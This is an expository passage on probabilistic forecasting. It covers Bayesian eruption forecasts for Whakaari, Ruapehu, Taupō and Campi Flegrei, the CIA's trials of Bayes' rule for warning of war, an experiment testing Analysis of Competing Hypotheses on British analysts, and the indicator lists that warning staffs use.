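All the experts used the same definitions for the hidden processes and the eruptions, so the organisers could still combine those answers. The combined network implied a 28% chance per month of an explosive eruption reaching beyond the main crater. Four such eruptions had occurred in the 210 months from 2001 to mid-2018, a rate of about 2% a month. Even in the much more active period from 1976 to 2000, the rate was 14%.

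The 28% was calculated from the experts' answers about each step, such as whether gas-rich magma was rising and whether it would then erupt, and nobody had to reconcile those answers with the eruption record. Averaging can also inflate a small probability. If ten experts say 1% and one says 60%, the average is 6.4%. For steam explosions, the individual results ranged from 0.6% to 60%. Averaging does not fully explain the 28%, though, since even the lowest individual result for any explosive eruption was 3%. The organisers had no time to discuss the results with the experts, and they warn readers to treat the results with caution.

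Two experts' answers, published in more detail, suggest that the disagreement was mainly about the starting probability. Before any readings, one gave a steam explosion a 0.62% chance in the next month and the other gave it 9.9%, a difference of a factor of 16. A high rate of earthquakes raised these figures to 1.4% and 25%. The likelihood ratios are about 2.3 and 3.0, so the two experts nearly agreed on how much the earthquakes should change the forecast. If that holds for experts more generally, organisers should take the base rate from records where they can and use the experts' time to estimate the likelihoods.

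### The eruption of 9 December 2019

Whakaari erupted on 9 December 2019 while 47 people, mostly tourists and guides, were on the island. Twenty-two of them died. GNS Science had raised the alert level from 1 to 2 on 18 November. At level 2 the group is supposed to make a 28-day forecast, so it should have had a current probability estimate when the volcano erupted. No published figure for that estimate has been found, nor any record that tour operators used one. Without the figure, we can't tell whether the group had judged the danger well.

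The group estimated probabilities to guide decisions about its own staff. The public received the alert level and written bulletins. An alert level describes a volcano's current activity and is not a forecast, so visitors could learn from level 2 that unrest had increased but not how likely an eruption was.

A threshold designed for a single scientist's trip also does not account for the cumulative risk of running tours every day. At the long-run rate of 2% a month, the chance of an eruption during any particular hour is about 1 in 36,000. But if visitors are on the island for four hours every day, the chance of an eruption while they are there is about 4% a year.

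The eruption also does not vindicate the pilot network's estimate of 28%. An eruption in a given month is 14 times as likely if the monthly probability is 28% rather than 2%, but a month without one is about 1.4 times as likely at 2%. Nine months without an eruption therefore outweigh one eruption, and Whakaari had not erupted since 2016.

Machine learning might have given a more specific warning. Christophersen and colleagues describe a model that Dempsey and others trained on the volcano's continuous tremor from January 2011 to January 2020. It gave alerts before four of the five sudden explosive eruptions in that period, but it also gave 58 false alerts, so only about 6% of its alerts came before an eruption. Closing an island to tourists 62 times to keep them away from four eruptions might well be worthwhile, but evacuating a town that often would not be.

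PreventionWeb's *Next-generation forecasting tool for volcanic eruptions* reports that Dempsey and Alberto Ardid also studied the seismic patterns before 41 eruptions at 24 volcanoes and found that some carry over from one volcano to another. This could help observatories that have never recorded an eruption on modern instruments, though they would still need to find out the false-alarm rate at their own volcano.

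### Learning Ruapehu's probabilities from its history

The network for Ruapehu, unlike the Whakaari pilot, takes its base rate from past eruptions. Ruapehu suits this approach because it erupts often and people have measured the temperature of its crater lake since the 1950s. The monitoring group helped choose the variables and the links between them. The source of the probabilities depended on how many eruptions each record covered.

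| Signs | Probability when no eruption follows | Probability before an eruption |
|---|---|---|
| Long records, such as lake temperature | Learned from data | Learned from data |
| Shorter records, with at most one eruption | Learned from data | Estimated by experts |
| Signs of two hidden processes | Estimated by experts | Estimated by experts |

The table slightly simplifies how the long records are handled. For those records, the network works in the other direction, learning the chance of an eruption for each combination of readings.

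In the middle row, the likelihood ratio combines monitoring records with expert judgement. Digital records of tremor, for example, begin in 2008, the year after Ruapehu's last eruption, so they can supply only the denominator, which is how often tremor is high when no eruption follows. Experts had to estimate the numerator, which is how often tremor is high when an eruption does follow. Between three and nine experts answered each question, and the organisers averaged their answers. Each expert also received a version of the network containing only their own probabilities, so they could see what their answers implied. The Whakaari experts never had the chance to do this as a group.

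The hidden processes are the two that scientists think lead to eruptions at Ruapehu. In one, magma rises to a shallow level and heats the lake. In the other, minerals seal the vent, so gas builds up underneath while the lake cools. The eruption of September 2007, which severely injured a climber, happened when the lake was colder than 13°C. A network that used only a hot lake as a warning sign would have missed it.

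Learning from data still involved judgment. The catalogue has 317 sufficiently large eruptions since 1830, but many happened within days of each other. Christophersen and colleagues wanted to forecast the first eruption after a quieter period, so they dropped any that came within 14 days of another. They also excluded two long eruptive episodes, in 1945–46 and 1995–97, which left 51 eruptions. Using the full catalogue as a base rate would have given a much higher forecast for the first eruption.

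Many records also have gaps. A standard algorithm, expectation-maximization, estimates the missing entries from the current probabilities, recalculates the probabilities from the completed records, and repeats both steps until the probabilities stabilize.

The software now calculates a new 91-day forecast every day. Unlike the time-stepping design for Santorini, it treats each day's readings as independent of the previous day's. Christophersen and colleagues plan to change this.

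### Agreement with the group

Christophersen and colleagues report that the network's retrospective forecasts "agree well" with the group's own estimates, which is fair for the long-run average. The table gives the yearly eruption rate implied by each set of forecasts for 2014 to 2022, along with two rates from the record. The last column gives the probability, at each rate, of eight years without an eruption, which is what happened.

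| Source | Eruptions per year | Chance of eight quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue, 1950–2022 | 0.28 | 11% |
| Ruapehu network | 0.21 | 18% |
| Monitoring group | 0.17 | 26% |
| Record since 2000 | 0.05 | 67% |

The quiet years are slight evidence against both the network and the group, but an outcome with an 18% or 26% chance is not unusual. The rate since 2000 looks best partly because it was calculated using those same years. Brier scores would not help either, because with no eruptions the lowest forecasts would always score best.

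The agreement is much weaker in particular episodes:

- In May 2016 the lake reached 46.3°C, its hottest since the 1995–96 eruptions. The network's forecast rose from about 5% to 23% eight to ten days before the group raised its own, and later peaked at 30%. It was back to normal after about 40 days, while the group's estimate stayed high for 56.
- From September to December 2018 the network's forecast moved between 10% and 45%. The group stayed at about 8% and left the alert level at 1.
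- In December 2020, when carbon dioxide reached a record level, the network's average forecast was about 12% and the group's was 30%.

No eruption followed in any of these episodes. The group's steady 8% in 2018 therefore scored better than the network's 45%, although even at 45%, an eruption was less likely than not.

The 2020 forecasts may be further apart than they look because they may cover different periods. At level 2, the group's estimates usually cover 28 days, while the network's always cover 91. At a constant rate, a 30% chance in 28 days is the same as a 69% chance in 91 days. Christophersen and colleagues compare the group's 30% with the network's highest values, not its average, and call the agreement good. Unless they had already converted the group's 30% to a 91-day figure, the two forecasts were far apart.

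The network's early response in 2016 is its most attractive result, since a scheduled panel will always be late for some changes. Part of that lead may come from data that would not have been available at the time. Scientists sample Ruapehu's gas and lake water only about once a month, and the study interpolated the values in between. Each interpolated value depends on the later sample, which nobody has yet during a live crisis. Carbon dioxide was one of the readings that raised the forecast in 2016.

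Christophersen and colleagues suggest that the group may have anchored on the long-term eruption rate, staying too close to that starting figure, which could explain why it barely reacted in 2018. The network may also have overreacted. Its forecast jumped each time the lake temperature crossed 31°C, the boundary of the "high" category, although a lake at 32°C is hardly different from one at 30°C. Tremor also affects the forecast very strongly. Christophersen and colleagues attribute this more to where the group set the boundary for "high" than to how important the experts thought tremor was. A higher boundary makes high readings rarer in quiet times, so each one looks like stronger evidence. To test the effect of such choices, they moved all the boundaries at random by up to 10% and reran the forecasts 500 times.

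As on Montserrat, even perfect agreement would not show that either forecast was accurate, because the group's members supplied many of the network's probabilities. Both forecasts also draw on the same eruption catalogue. If the group misunderstands what high tremor means before an eruption, the network's daily forecasts will repeat the mistake. Christophersen and colleagues accept that only further eruptions can properly test the network. Until then, a large gap between the forecasts is probably more useful than agreement, because it gives the group a reason to meet before the next scheduled round.

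### Turning readings into anomalies at Taupō

Taupō, a caldera under New Zealand's largest lake, last erupted explosively around AD 232, so forecasters have no monitored eruptions there to learn from. Scott, Bebbington and colleagues applied a forecasting model to 17 episodes of unrest at Taupō between 1877 and 2019, none of which led to an eruption (*Development of a Bayesian event tree for short-term eruption onset forecasting*, 2022).

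In a Bayesian event tree, the probability of each branch changes with monitoring data and past outcomes. The branches for Taupō cover whether there is unrest, whether magma is causing it, and whether the magma will erupt within 30 days. Thirty volcanologists and monitoring scientists chose the indicators for each branch and decided which readings would count as anomalous. The model then turned the anomalies into probabilities, which the experts did not estimate during the workshop.

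Small panels proposed indicators, and the whole workshop revised them until it reached a consensus. One panel member had suggested a yes-or-no indicator for an earthquake swarm. The workshop replaced it with a monthly count of earthquakes close in size to the largest one. A count of 50 or less is not anomalous, a count of 100 or more is fully anomalous, and anything between is partly so. Marzocchi, Sandri and colleagues (2024), in *From the detection of monitoring anomalies to the probabilistic forecast*, give the curve for such cases, which can be written as:

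z = ½ × [1 − cos(π × (reading − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit))]

Here z is the degree of anomaly, from 0 to 1. A count of 60 gives 0.10, a count of 75 gives 0.5 and a count of 90 gives 0.90. This gradual scale avoids the sudden jumps that troubled the Whakaari experts, but people still have to choose the limits.

For the first branch, one anomalous indicator is enough to establish unrest. For the other two, the model multiplies each degree of anomaly by a weight of 1 or 2 and adds up the results to get a total, Z. It then calculates:

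probability = 1 − a × exp(−b × Z)

The values of a and b are uncertain and shift as past episodes accumulate. Their starting averages are 0.75 and 1, which give these probabilities:

| Total anomaly, Z | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 1 | 72% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 96% |

Before the model is updated with data from past episodes, it gives magma that shows no sign of erupting a 25% chance of doing so within a month. Normal readings never lower that figure because the model counts only anomalies, whereas a Bayesian network can lower the probability of an eruption when readings are normal.

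### How high was too high?

The model gave high eruption probabilities for Taupō. For the 1922 unrest, which included damaging earthquakes and up to 3 m of subsidence, the probability peaked at 45% when the model used only the episodes known at the time, and at 27% when it used all 17. A professor in 1922 put the odds at one in six.

Scott and colleagues checked the whole set by multiplying the model's probabilities of no eruption in each episode. The result was 4.2%, so a record as quiet as the real one would have been unlikely if the model were right. They conclude that the model's eruption probabilities are unrealistically large.

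They had tried to prevent this. Worldwide, 10 of 60 recorded episodes of unrest at long-quiet calderas of this type led to an eruption, or one in six. They rejected that base rate for Taupō because it implied only a 4.5% chance that all 17 episodes there would pass without an eruption. They chose one in 60 instead, which implied a 75% chance. But the finished model gave the record almost exactly the same low chance as the rejected rate, equivalent to an average eruption probability of about 17% per episode, because the formula and the indicators had pushed the forecasts back up.

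One remedy is to add earlier episodes of unrest to the model's data. Scott and colleagues assumed that Taupō had been restless about once a decade since its last eruption, which implies about 180 episodes without an eruption, about 21 of them involving magma. Adding these raised the chance of the observed record to 35%. The assumption is reasonable, but nobody recorded most of those episodes.

The model also depends on how scientists classify the known episodes. In one calculation for 2019, the eruption probability was 30% if one of the 16 earlier episodes had involved magma, and 7.6% if ten had. The estimate falls because each past intrusion that did not lead to an eruption makes an eruption from the next one seem less likely. Santorini's network had the same weakness.

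Better data can also raise the forecast. Researchers had reprocessed the 2019 earthquake recordings and found some that did not fit ordinary slipping on a fault, a possible sign of moving fluid or magma. The peak eruption probability for the same volcano was 16% with the standard data and 42% with the reprocessed data. Some increase is justified if the extra analysis found real evidence of magma. But in a model that never counts normal readings against an eruption, each new instrument or method can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged.

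The weights had a similar effect. When Scott and colleagues gave every indicator a weight of 1, one forecast for 2019 fell from 16% to 5.5% and the other from 42% to 14%. The change made little difference for the other episodes.

### An entropy-based rule

Marzocchi and colleagues propose a simpler way to turn an anomaly score into a probability. They start from the entropy score, −ln(P), which measures how surprising an event would be if it had probability P. It is zero for a certain event and grows without limit as the event becomes less likely. Their rule uses the surprise of the event not happening:

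−ln(1 − P) = k + Z

Each extra unit of anomaly therefore adds the same amount of surprise. Rearranging gives:

P = 1 − a × exp(−Z), where a = exp(−k)

This formula closely resembles the Taupō one but omits b. The experts' weights now include its effect, so each weight's absolute size is meaningful, as well as its ratio to the others. The constant k sets the probability when no instrument shows an anomaly. It allows for signs that the instruments can't detect, so a poorly monitored volcano should have a higher k.

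Marzocchi and colleagues illustrate the rule with Campi Flegrei, a caldera near Naples that rose by up to 1.79 m during unrest between 1982 and 1984. They estimated the probability that magma was causing the unrest, not the probability of an eruption. Experts had already chosen the indicators and weights over five rounds of elicitation. For example, uplift of 5 to 15 cm in three months had a weight of 1, and new fractures had a weight of 0.2. With *a* set at 0.9, the probability is 10% when no indicator is anomalous. It reached 76% in September 1983, after a fracture had opened and deep earthquakes had occurred.

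The likelihood ratios implied by the rule show how it compares with Bayes' rule. With a at 0.9, the first full anomaly with a weight of 1 raises the probability from 10% to 67%, a ratio of about 18. A second raises it to 88%, a ratio of 3.6, and a third to 96%, a ratio of 3.0. The shrinking ratios give some protection against counting overlapping signs twice. But they also make an indicator's effect depend on how many others are already anomalous, even if all the indicators are conditionally independent. An unreliable sign that happens to come first moves the probability more than an equally weighted sign that comes third.

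The rule also has no input for how often each anomaly appears when magma is absent. Experts may consider this when they choose the weights, but unlike the tables in a Bayesian network, the weights don't record it.

But anyone with the readings can use the rule to calculate the probability within minutes, and the experts make their choices before a crisis puts them under pressure. Marzocchi and colleagues also put a distribution around each probability to show how confident the experts are in their indicators. If that confidence is equivalent to ten past observations, the 80% range around the September 1983 figure of 76% runs from 58% to 91%.

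They argue that their framework also makes the forecasts testable. Observers could collect all the periods with the same anomaly score and count how often the event followed. This would take a very long time for eruptions at Campi Flegrei, since the last one was in 1538. Scientists could test forecasts of magma movement sooner, but only if they could agree afterwards which episodes had involved it.

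## The CIA's trials of Bayes' rule, and later tests of analysts

The volcanologists who studied the Guadeloupe crisis in 2007 estimated how likely each sign would have been with and without moving magma. Analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had started treating intelligence reports the same way 40 years earlier. They wanted early warning of wars, and their indicators were radio broadcasts, photographs and informants' claims. The CIA has since declassified several of their papers.

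### Judging the evidence instead of the conclusion

An analyst normally reads the latest reports and forms an overall view of whether one country will attack another. In the CIA's trials, each analyst estimated the probability of an attack at the start. After that, the analyst judged only how likely each new report would be if an attack were coming and if one were not, and the organisers used Bayes' rule to calculate the new probability.

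Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* gives two reasons for dividing the work this way. Analysts tend to defend an opinion they have put on record, but they have nothing to defend when they only judge how well a report fits each hypothesis. Experiments by some psychologists also suggested that people are better at judging one piece of evidence than at combining many.

### The Middle East reports

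In 1973 the CIA's director, William Colby, told the agency to experiment with unconventional methods of political analysis. The first major project used Bayes' rule to estimate the chance of a military attack, according to *Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs* (Heuer, 1978). It led to three series of periodic reports, on North Vietnam, on the Soviet Union and China, and on Israel and its neighbours.

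Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, describes the series on Israel, which ran from autumn 1974 to June 1976. The analysts considered four hypotheses about the next 30 days:

- Syria, Israel and Egypt plan no major hostilities.
- Syria plans major military action against Israel.
- Israel plans to attack one or more Arab states.
- Egypt plans to disavow its disengagement agreement with Israel.

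Each analyst divided 100% among the four, usually giving the first between 70% and 95%. On the first day of each round, the analysts submitted every report they thought relevant, summarised in a sentence or two. A coordinator merged the lists and sent the result to everyone without saying who had contributed what. Each analyst then judged the reports alone by the next day. The published version listed the reports and showed the probabilities on a graph, including the range of opinion.

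Schweitzer illustrates the calculation with two hypotheses. An analyst puts the chance that Israel is planning a major offensive against Syria within 30 days at 10%. Jerusalem Radio then quotes the Israeli finance minister as saying that the country's economic situation is one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks there is a 99% chance that he would say this if Israel was planning the offensive, and an 80% chance that he would say it if not. The new probability is:

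(0.10 × 0.99) / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.12

The likelihood ratio is only 1.24, so an analyst working informally would probably ignore the statement. But 11 reports of the same strength would raise the probability from 10% to 54% if they were conditionally independent. Schweitzer considers this a major advantage, because many small items can together outweigh a large one, and the most recent or striking report need not dominate.

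The total depends heavily on the analyst's numbers, though. If the analyst had said 95% and 90% instead of 99% and 80%, the same 11 reports would have raised the probability to only 17%. Few people could confidently say which pair of numbers was right. And if all 11 were speeches repeating one government message about the economy, they would count as a single report, which would raise the probability to only 12% even with the original numbers.

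### Finding the source of a disagreement

In August 1969 several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably launch a major attack on China within a month. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes an experiment with six senior analysts from different CIA offices. Their starting probabilities for an attack in September ranged from 20% to 85%. In earlier arguments, analysts had accused one another of overlooking crucial facts, but nobody could check these accusations because no record existed of what each analyst had considered.

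The experiment created that record. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, visited Beijing in September, Analyst B's numbers showed that he thought the visit was irrelevant, while Analyst E considered it a strong sign that there would be no war. Their superiors still had to decide who was right, but they could now ask specifically about the visit.

The CIA's internal critique of the Vietnam reports (1974) similarly found that analysts who concentrated on supplies and battlefield intelligence usually rated a North Vietnamese offensive as much more likely than those who followed politics did. The shared list also sometimes gave analysts reports they would otherwise have received late or not at all.

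### Did the analysts revise too little?

The CIA's interest in Bayes' rule came partly from experiments at the University of Michigan, which Zlotnick describes in *A Theorem for Prediction*. Students drew poker chips from one of two boxes without knowing which. One box had 60% red chips and 40% blue, and the other had the reverse. After 12 red and 8 blue chips, the odds are about 5 to 1 that the chips came from the mostly red box. After 56 red and 44 blue, they are well over 100 to 1. The students became more confident as they drew more chips, but by far less than the evidence justified.

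A second experiment used invented intelligence reports about a possible war. When the participants' own likelihood ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war (95%), the odds they stated directly were typically 2 to 1 (67%). When the ratios implied 19 to 1 in favour of peace, they said about 6 to 1 (86%).

The poker-chip experiment has a correct answer, so it shows that the students revised too little. The war experiment shows only that people's conclusions did not match their ratios. They may have been too cautious in drawing conclusions from good ratios, or they may have sensibly discounted overlapping reports, which simply multiplying the ratios doesn't do.

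As the calculated probabilities fell in the Vietnam reports, the analysts' own views followed a week or two later. Several analysts complained early on that the formula gave lower probabilities than they were comfortable with, but most later accepted the lower figures. The CIA critique treats this as evidence that the method overcame natural caution. That may be right, because an analyst who can predict that next week's estimate will be lower should lower this week's. But people who see a calculated figure every week may also move towards it just because they are used to it, and the critique describes no comparison group that worked without the formula.

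Frequent small revisions can result from good or bad handling of evidence. Bayes' rule produces small revisions when reports are weak, as in the finance minister example, but an analyst who keeps counting the same report will also revise often and slightly.

The outcomes don't settle the matter either:

| Trial | Possible event | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Replay, in 1967 | Soviet missiles sent to Cuba in 1962 | Yes, as the organisers knew |
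| Live, September 1969 | Soviet attack on China | No |
| Live, late 1973 to June 1974 | Major North Vietnamese offensive | No |
| Live, from summer 1974 | War between the Soviet Union and China | No |
| Live, autumn 1974 to June 1976 | Arab-Israeli hostilities | No |

In the 1969 trial, Bayes' rule gave five of the six analysts a lower probability of war every week than their intuition did. No war followed, so the calculated figures were better for those five. Analyst B, who had started at 85%, always had a higher figure under Bayes' rule, so the method made his forecast worse. Fisk concludes that the trial did not prove the method superior for forecasting, and recommends it mainly for keeping track of analysts' judgments.

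As in Ruapehu's quiet years, the lowest forecast would have scored best. Someone who said 1% every week would have beaten both methods in all four live trials. Zlotnick saw early that most live trials would end with no change, so a fair test would need a great many of them to include enough surprises.

### Replaying the Cuban missile crisis

The remaining option was to replay a past crisis with the evidence available at the time. In 1967 the CIA did this for the weeks before the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. The organisers started with odds of 10 to 1 against missiles in January 1962, then applied a likelihood ratio for each group of reports. The odds were 3 to 1 against by mid-September, which supported the official estimate published that month, and even by the end of the first week of October. Aerial photographs confirmed the missiles about a week later.

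This apparently useful warning depends heavily on the starting odds. All the evidence together shifted the odds by a factor of ten, so starting odds of 50 to 1 against would have ended at 5 to 1 against, a probability of only 17%. Zlotnick suggests that when reports are few, the best an analyst can do may be to say how far they have shifted the odds. Officials in October 1962 would then have learned that missiles were becoming much more likely, even if they disagreed about how likely missiles had been in January.

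As in the Guadeloupe study, the people assigning the ratios also knew how the crisis had ended.

### Unreliable and repeated reports

Intelligence sources can lie or make mistakes. In the Cuban replay, analysts gave each source a reliability rating, r, from 0 to 1. If the doubt was whether a source had made the whole thing up, they reduced the likelihood ratio, L, as follows:

adjusted likelihood ratio = Lʳ

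One informant quoted a Cuban, possibly Che Guevara, as calling the NATO bases a belt around the Soviet Union and saying that Cuba would be the buckle by September. The analysts judged this report 1.5 times as likely if missiles were coming as if they were not, but they gave the source a rating of 0.5, which reduced the ratio to 1.22. Signs of friction between Cuba and the Soviet Union had a ratio of 0.83 and a rating of 0.8, for an adjusted ratio of 0.86. Together, the two pieces of evidence raised the odds that missiles were coming by only about 6%.

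A reliability rating can easily become circular. By 1962 agents and refugees had made more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba, and aerial photography had confirmed none of them. An analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never take such a risk would naturally call the next refugee unreliable, and so use the conclusion to dismiss the evidence. For reports like these, Zlotnick recommends leaving out the rating and asking how much more likely such unconfirmed reports would be if missiles were coming than if they were not. The volcanologists took the same approach to the report of fresh glass on Guadeloupe.

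For the Middle East series, Schweitzer asked analysts to allow for each source's reliability when they chose their probabilities. This saved time, but nobody could tell afterwards whether a ratio close to 1 meant that the source was doubtful or that the event was ambiguous.

Repeated reports also created a risk of double counting. The Cuban replay grouped reports about the same event into one unit, and in the 1969 trial the organisers merged overlapping items into a master list. Schweitzer told analysts who thought two items overlapped to rate only one. These rules prevent the worst double counting, but they treat any two reports as either the same or separate, when many overlap only partly. Grouping also leaves fewer pieces of evidence, so the starting odds have more influence on the result.

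### Silence, old evidence and warnings

Analysts receive reports of troop movements much more often than reports that troops have stayed in their barracks. During quiet weeks in the Vietnam trial, the calculated probabilities did not change because analysts had nothing to enter, although the lack of activity might have been informative. The Santorini network similarly distinguished an instrument that has failed from one that shows no signal.

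When it seemed necessary, Schweitzer added a question about how likely it was, under each hypothesis, that only the reported events would occur and that someone would see them. This deals with the problem in principle, but the question is hard because the analyst has to estimate how good the country's intelligence collection is as well as what the other side would do.

Old reports raised a similar difficulty. A government's assurance in January is weaker evidence about its policy in June, since the policy may have changed. The question in the Vietnam trial was whether there would be an offensive before a fixed date, and the CIA critique suggests that a moving period of 30 or 90 days would have been more useful to officials. The Middle East series used such a period, though someone still had to decide when a report was too old to count. The organisers dropped those reports and recalculated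 from the analysts' original probabilities, which they updated at intervals.

Some evidence also affects the event it is supposed to predict. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting missiles in Cuba. He was more likely to say this if missiles were coming, so an analyst applying the rule mechanically would have raised the probability of missiles. But Kennedy hoped his warning would make them less likely. For such cases, Zlotnick advises the analyst to imagine that the odds were even before the warning, judge what they would be after it, and use those odds as the likelihood ratio. This gives a usable number, but it requires the analyst to judge the conclusion directly, which the method was meant to avoid.

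### Hypotheses left off the list

Schweitzer admits that the four Middle East hypotheses did not cover every possibility and might overlap. Because their probabilities had to add up to 100%, any outcome left off the list effectively had a probability of zero, and no report could raise it. The organisers replaced any zero an analyst gave with a very small number, but they could do this only for hypotheses on the list.

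A broad hypothesis such as "no attack" can also cover several different situations. Zlotnick gives the example of a large country that moves troops towards a small neighbour. The country may intend to invade, may only be trying to frighten the neighbour, or may intend neither, and "no attack" covers both of the last two.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a movement is 90% likely before an invasion, 80% likely if the country only wants to apply pressure, and 5% likely otherwise. If an analyst at first thinks that 10% of the cases without an invasion would involve pressure, the movement is 12.5% likely without an invasion, and its likelihood ratio for invasion is 7.2. After weeks of threats and propaganda, the analyst may raise the share involving pressure to 95%. The movement is then about 76% likely without an invasion, and its likelihood ratio falls to 1.2.

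A dramatic new report can therefore have little effect when earlier reports have already ruled out the peaceful explanation it would have contradicted. This is why people looking back at a crisis often see an obvious warning in a report that analysts at the time reasonably considered ambiguous.

### Working backwards from a preferred answer

An analyst who wants to keep the probability of war high can choose likelihood ratios that do so. The CIA critique discussed pressure to conform but reported no problem with it, partly because the Vietnam analysts were experienced and judged reports one at a time. Schweitzer reports that a few participants in the early studies did manipulate their figures when the published graph showed their names.

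He removed the names from the graph of calculated figures and added a separate graph of personal hunches, where each analyst could openly take a position on a related question. He says this almost entirely solved the problem. Analysts no longer had a public reason to manipulate the figures, but they could still do so anonymously. The detailed record gave some further protection, because a coordinator could notice if someone consistently gave odd ratios.

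### Why the method did not become routine

In 1978 the CIA still did very little political research with formal methods, and Heuer expected this to continue. Analysts usually wrote narrative essays to explain events they regarded as unique, such as what would happen in Yugoslavia after its leader, Tito, died. Many such questions have no short list of separate outcomes, and Schweitzer accepts that Bayes' rule is unsuitable for them. He also thinks the rule needs a steady flow of reports and an event that requires visible preparation.

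The procedure was slow, even for warning of war. The Middle East reports were at least three days old when they reached readers, mainly because of the time taken by mapping and printing. Analysts in the Vietnam trial spent only half an hour to two hours a week on the procedure, but in a real crisis the people the organisers most needed would have been busy with ordinary reporting. The CIA critique mentions plans for an interactive computer program that might have solved this.

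Support from senior officials also mattered. Heuer recalls that many analysts were sceptical or hostile at first, and that Colby's personal interest helped secure cooperation. Ed Proctor, who oversaw the CIA's analysis, liked that each analyst had to judge each piece of evidence explicitly. But he complained in 1974 that the draft critique contained no recommendations for what the agency should do next.

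The method also had no dramatic success. The Vietnam trial ended in June 1974, the year before North Vietnam launched the offensive that won the war. In a conventional estimate of May 1974, quoted in a later CIA paper, analysts had judged a major offensive unlikely through June 1975 but expected the risk to grow. A longer trial could have shown whether Bayes' rule gave an earlier warning.

More basically, Bayes' rule corrects mistakes in combining judgments, but not the mistakes intelligence analysts often make in judging individual reports. Zlotnick therefore proposed using the rule only as a check on ordinary analysis. If the two disagreed, analysts would review their reasoning.

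### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

In the late 1970s, Richards Heuer headed the CIA division responsible for new analytical methods. He later developed the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), in which analysts also compare each piece of evidence with every hypothesis but do not use probabilities. The US and British governments recommend ACH in their guides for analysts.

In ACH, the analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 to +2. The analyst removes evidence that doesn't distinguish between the hypotheses, then adds up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis. The analyst judges the hypothesis with the total closest to zero to be the most likely.

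Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, give an example in which one hypothesis has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH counts only the negative ratings, so it prefers the second hypothesis, whose negative total is −1 instead of −2, although four of the five pieces of evidence strongly support the first. The method also does not require analysts to consider base rates.

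### Testing ACH on British analysts

Mandel and colleagues randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts into two equal groups. One group had just completed ACH training and had to use the method, while the other used any approach its members chose. On average, the participants had been analysts for only 14 months.

They had to judge which of four fictional tribes a detained man belonged to. The instructions listed 12 of the man's characteristics, such as his age and the languages he spoke, and stated how common each was in each tribe. They also gave each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%). If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

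| Average result | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Error per probability, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the facts | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The differences in the first three rows could be due to chance, but ACH clearly did not produce the large improvement its supporters would expect. Both groups gave probabilities that added up to far more than 100%, an error that cannot occur when analysts leave the final calculation to Bayes' rule.

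ACH helped analysts recognise which facts were useful, but those who did this best were hardly more accurate than the others in their group. This is some evidence for the CIA's original idea that people can judge pieces of evidence fairly well and still combine them badly. The experiment did not test whether applying Bayes' rule to the analysts' own judgments would have helped.

### Correcting and averaging the answers

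Mandel and colleagues then adjusted each analyst's answers to add up to 100%, changing them as little as possible. For example, answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% became 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. The adjustment reduced the average error by 35%, from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9 points, 61% below the original error.

These gains are less impressive when compared with simple guesses. Ignoring all the information and giving each tribe 25% would have produced an average error of about 13 points, which is better than the typical analyst even after adjustment. Repeating the four population shares and ignoring the 12 facts would have produced an error of about 10 points, almost as good as the average of all 50 analysts. Much of the improvement therefore came from removing extreme answers. Mandel and colleagues found that averaging random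 numbers reduced the error by a similar amount.

But averaging also improved the ranking of the tribes, which it could not do with random numbers, so the analysts' answers did contain some information. Most of the reduction in error came from combining two or three people's answers. Giving more weight to analysts with more consistent original answers worked slightly less well than a simple average.

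The task was also easier than real intelligence work in that participants were given every likelihood and told to assume that the man's answers were truthful. The CIA's analysts had to estimate the likelihoods and decide which sources to believe. A method that fails on the simpler task may still help analysts think of hypotheses or organise a large file, but its supporters would need to show this separately.

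*Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, criticises Heuer and his co-author Pherson for blaming failures on emotion and bias while ignoring errors of logic. It reports no experiment, and no controlled test of ACH or similar techniques from 2025 or 2026 has turned up.

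## Indicator lists and the warnings of 1973, 1990 and 2022

Bayes' rule helps an analyst weigh a report once it has arrived, but it does not show which reports to look for. Governments keep small warning staffs to watch for preparations for an attack. Their main tool for deciding what to look for is an indicator list, which they write in advance. US agencies began writing such lists in about 1948, fearing a surprise attack by the Soviet Union. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, count indicators among the most common structured techniques American analysts use.

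### From a plan of attack to a list

The staff begins by working out how a particular country would prepare for war. The list includes steps any army must take, such as bringing up fuel and ammunition, and steps set out in the country's own manuals and mobilisation laws. The best guide is what the country did before its last war, though it may not have fought one recently. After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, American analysts revised several items on their lists to match what they had seen. Analysts learn less from a crisis that ends peacefully, because they cannot be sure which steps were preparations for war.

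Analysts then turn each step into something a person or sensor could observe. "Mobilisation" is too vague, so a full list may break it into a dozen items. The staff sends these to collectors, such as embassy officials and satellite operators, and asks them to report what they see. A collector who receives a long general list tends to lock it in the safe and forget it. A short list for one city or port would probably be more useful.

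Each indicator on the list also needs a baseline, since the same troops may go to the same border every autumn. Errors in the baseline are easy to miss. American warning specialists estimated that conditions were fairly normal about 95% of the time, so a staff that reported "normal" every week without receiving any information would usually be right. A long run of correct "normal" reports is therefore weak evidence that the staff could detect an attack.

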